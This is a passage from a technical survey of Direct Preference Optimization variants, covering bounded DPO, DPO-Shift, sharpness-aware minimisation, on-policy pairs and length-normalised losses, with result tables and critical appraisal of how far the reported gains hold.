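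A simpler remedy adds an SFT term, −α log π(y⁺ | x), to the DPO loss. The upward push on log π(y⁺ | x) then has strength β(1 − σ(m)) + α, where m is the margin. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that α stays constant while DPO's part shrinks as m grows. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT part is 20 times as strong as DPO's at the start and 84 times as strong at a margin of 2, so the run is mostly SFT. The balance also depends on whether the SFT term sums or averages over tokens. For a 200-token response, averaging divides the SFT term's strength by 200 at the same α.

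Cho and colleagues propose bounded DPO (BDPO), which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its probabilities under the trained model (weight w) and the reference model (weight 1 − w). This average cannot fall below the reference model's term. With w = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the rejected response can therefore add at most 0.07 to the quantity inside σ, and any further increase must come from the preferred response. At the same pair weight, the downward push on the rejected response is half as strong as in plain DPO at the start of training, and 9% as strong once the response has lost nine tenths of its probability.

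The bound guarantees that if training uses a single pair and every step lowers the loss, the preferred response's probability stays at least 1 − w times its reference value. With w = 0.5, its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69, whereas it fell by dozens of units in the refusal experiments. The guarantee doesn't extend to a full dataset, where the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises. In the single-pair case, BDPO's ideal solution gives the preferred response a probability of one, which would eliminate all variety if training reached it.

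To compare the methods' effects on probability, Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, both responses became less likely. All three remedies made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but the run with the SFT term drifted far from the reference model, while DPO-Positive and BDPO stayed close to it. The team then trained on larger datasets and measured performance:

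| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO, w = 0.5 | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO did best in every column, but its lead over the next-best method was small, and the team ran each configuration only once. In the Olmo 3 project, IFEval scores varied by about a point between runs. The SFT term slightly lowered the mathematics score, and DPO-Positive did no better than DPO in the larger model. Raising the preferred response's probability therefore brought modest benefits at most.

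An SFT term can also reduce general helpfulness. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this with two other preference losses, ORPO and ASFT, which originally included an SFT term. On a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already gone through SFT, including the term lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.1% to 13.4% for ORPO and from 16.4% to 11.4% for ASFT. DPO scored 23.4%. But in the refusal experiments, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, so its value depends on whether the task has few acceptable responses or many.

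### Trading the margin for probability

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1. For a small step, the preferred response's log-probability then changes by C(‖g⁺‖² − f × g⁺·g⁻). In the earlier example, ‖g⁺‖² = 1, ‖g⁻‖² = 4 and the inner product is 1.2. Under DPO, the preferred response's log-probability changes by −0.2C and the rejected one's by −2.8C. With f = 0.8, the changes are +0.04C and −2.0C. The preferred response's log-probability no longer falls, but the gap between the two grows by 2.04C instead of 2.6C.

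Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off occurs whenever the gradients overlap in the usual way. In a Llama 3 8B SFT model, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so a smaller f would make the preferred response more likely in those pairs. For 81.7% of pairs, a smaller f would slow the growth of the margin. In experiments, lower values of f made the preferred responses more likely and reduced preference accuracy, as predicted, though accuracy hardly changed at f = 0.95. When f was raised above one, to 1.05, the Llama model soon wrote unreadable text.

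The effect on generated answers is less clear. The team tried ten fixed values of f and six schedules that changed it during training, and scored the models on MT-Bench:

| Setting | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Only seven of the sixteen settings outperformed DPO with Llama, and only three did with Qwen. The best setting differed between the models. Choosing the best of sixteen after seeing the scores would produce some gain by chance. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons with DPO when f was close to one. However, the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and considered how close each response came to it, which favours a method designed to keep such answers likely.

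The preferred test responses had a perplexity of 4.5 under DPO-Shift with f = 0.95 and 19.0 under DPO. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so each token was on average about four times as likely under DPO-Shift. Yang and colleagues also noticed that the DPO model generally wrote longer and less meaningful answers.

### Weakening the squeeze

Squeezing is strongest when DPO pushes down responses that the model already considers unlikely. Ren and Sutherland therefore make the rejected responses likelier first, by running SFT on both responses in each pair and then DPO as usual. They compared the resulting models with the ordinary pipeline, using two judges:

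| DPO epochs | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

SFT on both the preferred and rejected responses gives a slightly worse model before DPO, as expected after training on rejected answers. After DPO, the model outperforms one trained with the ordinary pipeline, though its lead is much smaller when Claude is the judge. Part of the gain may come from training on twice as many answers during SFT. The method also assumes that rejected responses are reasonable, but in safety data they may be the harmful answers that developers don't want the model to learn.

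*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, ICLR 2026) changes the optimiser instead. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The full method nearly doubles the time per step, but the paper's version moves only the output layer's weights in the first step and adds 2–3%.

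The theory uses the same simplified setting as Ren and Sutherland's, with fixed hidden states, and shows that SAM slows the growth of the most likely token. In GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, the preferred responses became more likely with SAM and the model's most likely responses stopped gaining. Its effect on win rates varied:

| Test | DPO | DPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, against the preferred responses | 56.4% | 60.5% |
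| Reddit summaries, against the preferred responses | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 23.1% |

On Reddit summaries, SAM's win rate was 36.6% with ρ = 0.0001 but only 29.9%, well below DPO's, with ρ = 0.001. Luo and colleagues tried three values of ρ for SAM and used published settings for DPO, so SAM had more tuning on these tasks.

They also repeated the refusal test on Gemma-2B-IT. On held-out prompts, the refusal rate was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with SAM. Training on only the half of the pairs with the lowest CHES scores gave 78.5%, and combining that filter with SAM gave 87.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 prompts, which would mean that DPO with SAM produced only three more refusals than plain DPO. The combination has a clearer advantage, with six more refusals than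 filtering alone. Plain DPO reduced refusals far less here than in the original experiment, so this test covered only a mild form of the problem.

Another approach changes the strength of the downward push. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a weight

σ((average log-probability per token − floor)/τ)

where the average is for the rejected response under the current model. The weight approaches zero when that response is already very unlikely, and the constant τ sets how abruptly this happens. On image captioning with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that processes images and text, this method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 136.9 for DPO. It also scored higher on two sets of questions about images, 74.6% against 71.1% and 89.6% against 84.9%. However, the method includes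 a modified SFT stage, so these scores don't isolate the weight. The paper describes that stage as keeping rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, but its formula penalises the model when they become too likely.

Wang and colleagues vary the push by training stage, in nearly the opposite direction. They multiply the upward part of the DPO gradient by 2(1 − s) and the downward part by 2s, where s rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a chosen stretch of training. Keeping s at 0.5 gives standard DPO. This schedule gave higher AlpacaEval win rates than DPO for Pythia 2.8B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3 8B, over three seeds. That is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that removing the downward push early in training lowered the win rate, though a gradual change may behave differently from an abrupt one. The schedule also strengthens the downward push late in training, when rejected responses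 have become unlikely and theory predicts the most squeezing, so tests of this method should also measure diversity.

### Sampling pairs from the model being trained

Using on-policy pairs, which are sampled from the model being trained, avoids very unlikely rejected responses without changing the loss. In iterative DPO, developers sample several responses to each prompt from the current model, rank them with a reward model or a judge, train on the resulting pairs, and repeat with the new model. Like online DPO, this loses much of the original method's simplicity.

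Fresh samples help only if they are ranked well. Further rounds helped the Gemma 2B model much less when the implicit reward was used to rank the samples. Each round that uses the latest model as its reference also resets every margin to zero. The penalty then limits drift from the previous round's model rather than from the original SFT model, so the total drift can keep growing.

Sampling only the rejected responses from the current model is not enough. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that when the preferred responses are fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones, DPO essentially reduces to SFT on the preferred responses. Raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others, so g⁻ averages to zero over a model's own samples. If all pairs had the same weight, the downward pushes would therefore cancel on average. When the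 model writes both responses and a judge ranks them, the rejected ones are no longer typical samples, so the pushes don't cancel and the model can learn from them.

On-policy data can make likelihood displacement worse, as in the chat models whose refusal rates fell. Two responses from the same model often have similar meanings, so their gradients overlap more. Sampling more candidates and pairing those that differ clearly in quality can reduce the overlap, but the rejected responses may then be less typical of the model. Pan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which relying heavily on on-policy data made training unstable.

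### Quality of the preferred response or contrast within the pair

Developers disagree about whether to make the preferred response as good as possible, make the rejected one as bad as possible, or keep the difference between them small and precise. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods maximise the gap in quality between the two responses, while others favour minimal edits.

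Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the preferred and rejected responses separately. Better preferred responses consistently improved the trained model when the rejected responses were fixed, and they also helped when the quality gap stayed the same. Changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference when the preferred responses were fixed. *AIR* (2025) reports a similar result from comparing pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 with pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less, while keeping the distribution of score gaps constant. Models trained on the high-scoring pairs scored 9.35 points higher overall, 9.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.1 points higher on Arena-Hard.

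*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), by contrast, finds that a model can learn from pairs in which even the preferred response is weak. Olmo 3 Think, for example, learned from being trained to prefer responses that it did not benefit from imitating.

DPO's ideal solution helps reconcile these findings. As in the sycophancy results, it amplifies differences between the sources of the preferred and rejected responses, by raising the ratio of their probabilities to the power 1/β. Pan and colleagues infer that the preferred responses limit how good the model can become. At β = 1, if the rejected responses come from the reference model, the ideal model reproduces the source of the preferred responses. With a smaller β, it exaggerates the ways that source differs from the reference model. Suppose a useful habit appears in 60% of preferred responses and 50% of rejected ones, and the rejected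 ones again come from the reference model. The odds of the habit are 1.5 times as high in the preferred responses. With β = 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and shows the habit in 98% of its answers.

A weak preferred response can therefore teach a strong model if it is better in the right respect. The same amplification applies to unwanted differences, such as length or sycophancy, so a larger contrast isn't automatically safer. *Differential Information Distribution* derives how the rejected responses should be distributed if the preferred ones come from the reference model:

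ideal source of rejected responses ∝ π₀ × (π₀/π⋆)^β

where π⋆ is the model that developers want. With β = 0.1, a response that should become ten times as likely has to appear only about 20% less often among the rejected responses than under the reference model, before normalisation. In theory, then, a slight but accurate contrast is enough. In practice, noise in the labels can hide such a small difference, which is a reason to use clearer pairs.

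The experiments therefore support improving the preferred responses first, when developers can obtain better ones. The contrast between preferred and rejected responses matters most when the model is already about as good as the available answers, because SFT on those answers would improve it little.

### Length-normalised losses

The simplest length-normalised loss keeps DPO's reference model and divides each log-ratio by the length of its response, as the Tülu 3 project did. SimPO normalises too, but without a reference model. With n⁺ and n⁻ for the two lengths and γ for the lead it requires, its loss is

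−log σ((β/n⁺) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/n⁻) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ)

With this change, a longer response doesn't contribute more to the margin when training raises the log-probability of every token by the same amount. The change adds almost no computation, but it needs a much larger β.

Length normalisation removes one source of length bias, but if judges favour long answers, the preference labels will still be biased towards them. Normalisation also changes how strongly training pushes each token. At the same pair weight, a token in a 100-token response gets four times the push of one in a 400-token response. The preferred response can still become less likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. If its average log-probability falls by 0.1 per token, a 400-token response becomes e⁴⁰ times less likely. SimPO has no reference model to measure such drift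 against.

The evidence for shorter answers at equal quality is suggestive. In one test by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO, which used length-normalised probabilities, had a win rate of 17.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 20.0% for DPO. After correction for length, ORPO scored 24.1% and DPO 23.4%. Longer DPO answers would produce this pattern, but the differences are within the margin of error and the two losses differ in other ways. The length penalty and the down-weighting of extra tokens described earlier have more direct support, because researchers measured answer length.

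### How far the gains survive equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared DPO with seven other losses on the same data, starting from the same SFT models. They tuned β and the learning rate separately for each loss. The table shows the best win rates for Llama 3.2 3B against the dataset's summaries on 500 Reddit posts, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2% |
| IPO | 91.4% |
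| SimPO | 91.6% |
| ORPO | 90.2% |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% |
| NCA | 91.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% |
| ASFT | 87.2% |

With 500 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so only ASFT clearly differs from the rest. Tuning alone had effects as large as those papers often report for a new loss. In an 8B model, adding and tuning β raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3.

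In larger models, losses that use only the difference between the two responses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) still outperformed losses that score each response separately (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). With Mistral 7B, every loss in the first group outperformed every loss in the second on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and the 8B Llama model showed a similar split. Scoring each response separately lets a loss directly reward a higher probability for the preferred response, but Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that it wastes capacity on shifting all the responses to a prompt up or down together. Models trained with losses that could prevent displacement can thus score lower on general helpfulness. The study did not include BDPO, DPO-Shift or SAM, so it did not test their advantages over an equally tuned DPO.

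*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants, including DPO-Positive, changing only the loss and keeping the data, model and training settings fixed. Each method had five runs with Qwen 2.5 1.5B on grade-school mathematics problems. DPO averaged 49.8%. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better, and SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. ORPO scored 53.9%, but DPO's results varied so much between runs that a variant would have needed a gain of roughly six points to be significantly better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against large improvements than against moderate ones.

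Li used the same learning rate and β = 0.1 across the main comparison rather than tuning them for each method, which probably put SimPO at a disadvantage. SimPO's loss is length-normalised, so for a 250-token response, 0.1 corresponds to only 0.0004 in the original loss. The ranking also changed with model size. At 7B, where training adjusted only small added matrices, SimPO reached 85.8%, DPO 83.9% and SFT 76.4%. Part of SimPO's lead came from better-formatted answers. On general benchmarks outside mathematics, the methods differed by less than a point at both sizes.

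Plain DPO also gains from tuning. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran a dense grid of settings on models of several sizes from one family and found that results depended strongly on the learning rate and β. The settings with the lowest validation loss corresponded only weakly to those with the best benchmark scores. Mahadik concludes that developers need to tune DPO for each model, dataset and evaluation goal. Researchers who take their DPO baseline from a published recipe, or select it by validation loss, can therefore credit a new loss with gains that better settings for plain DPO would have brought.
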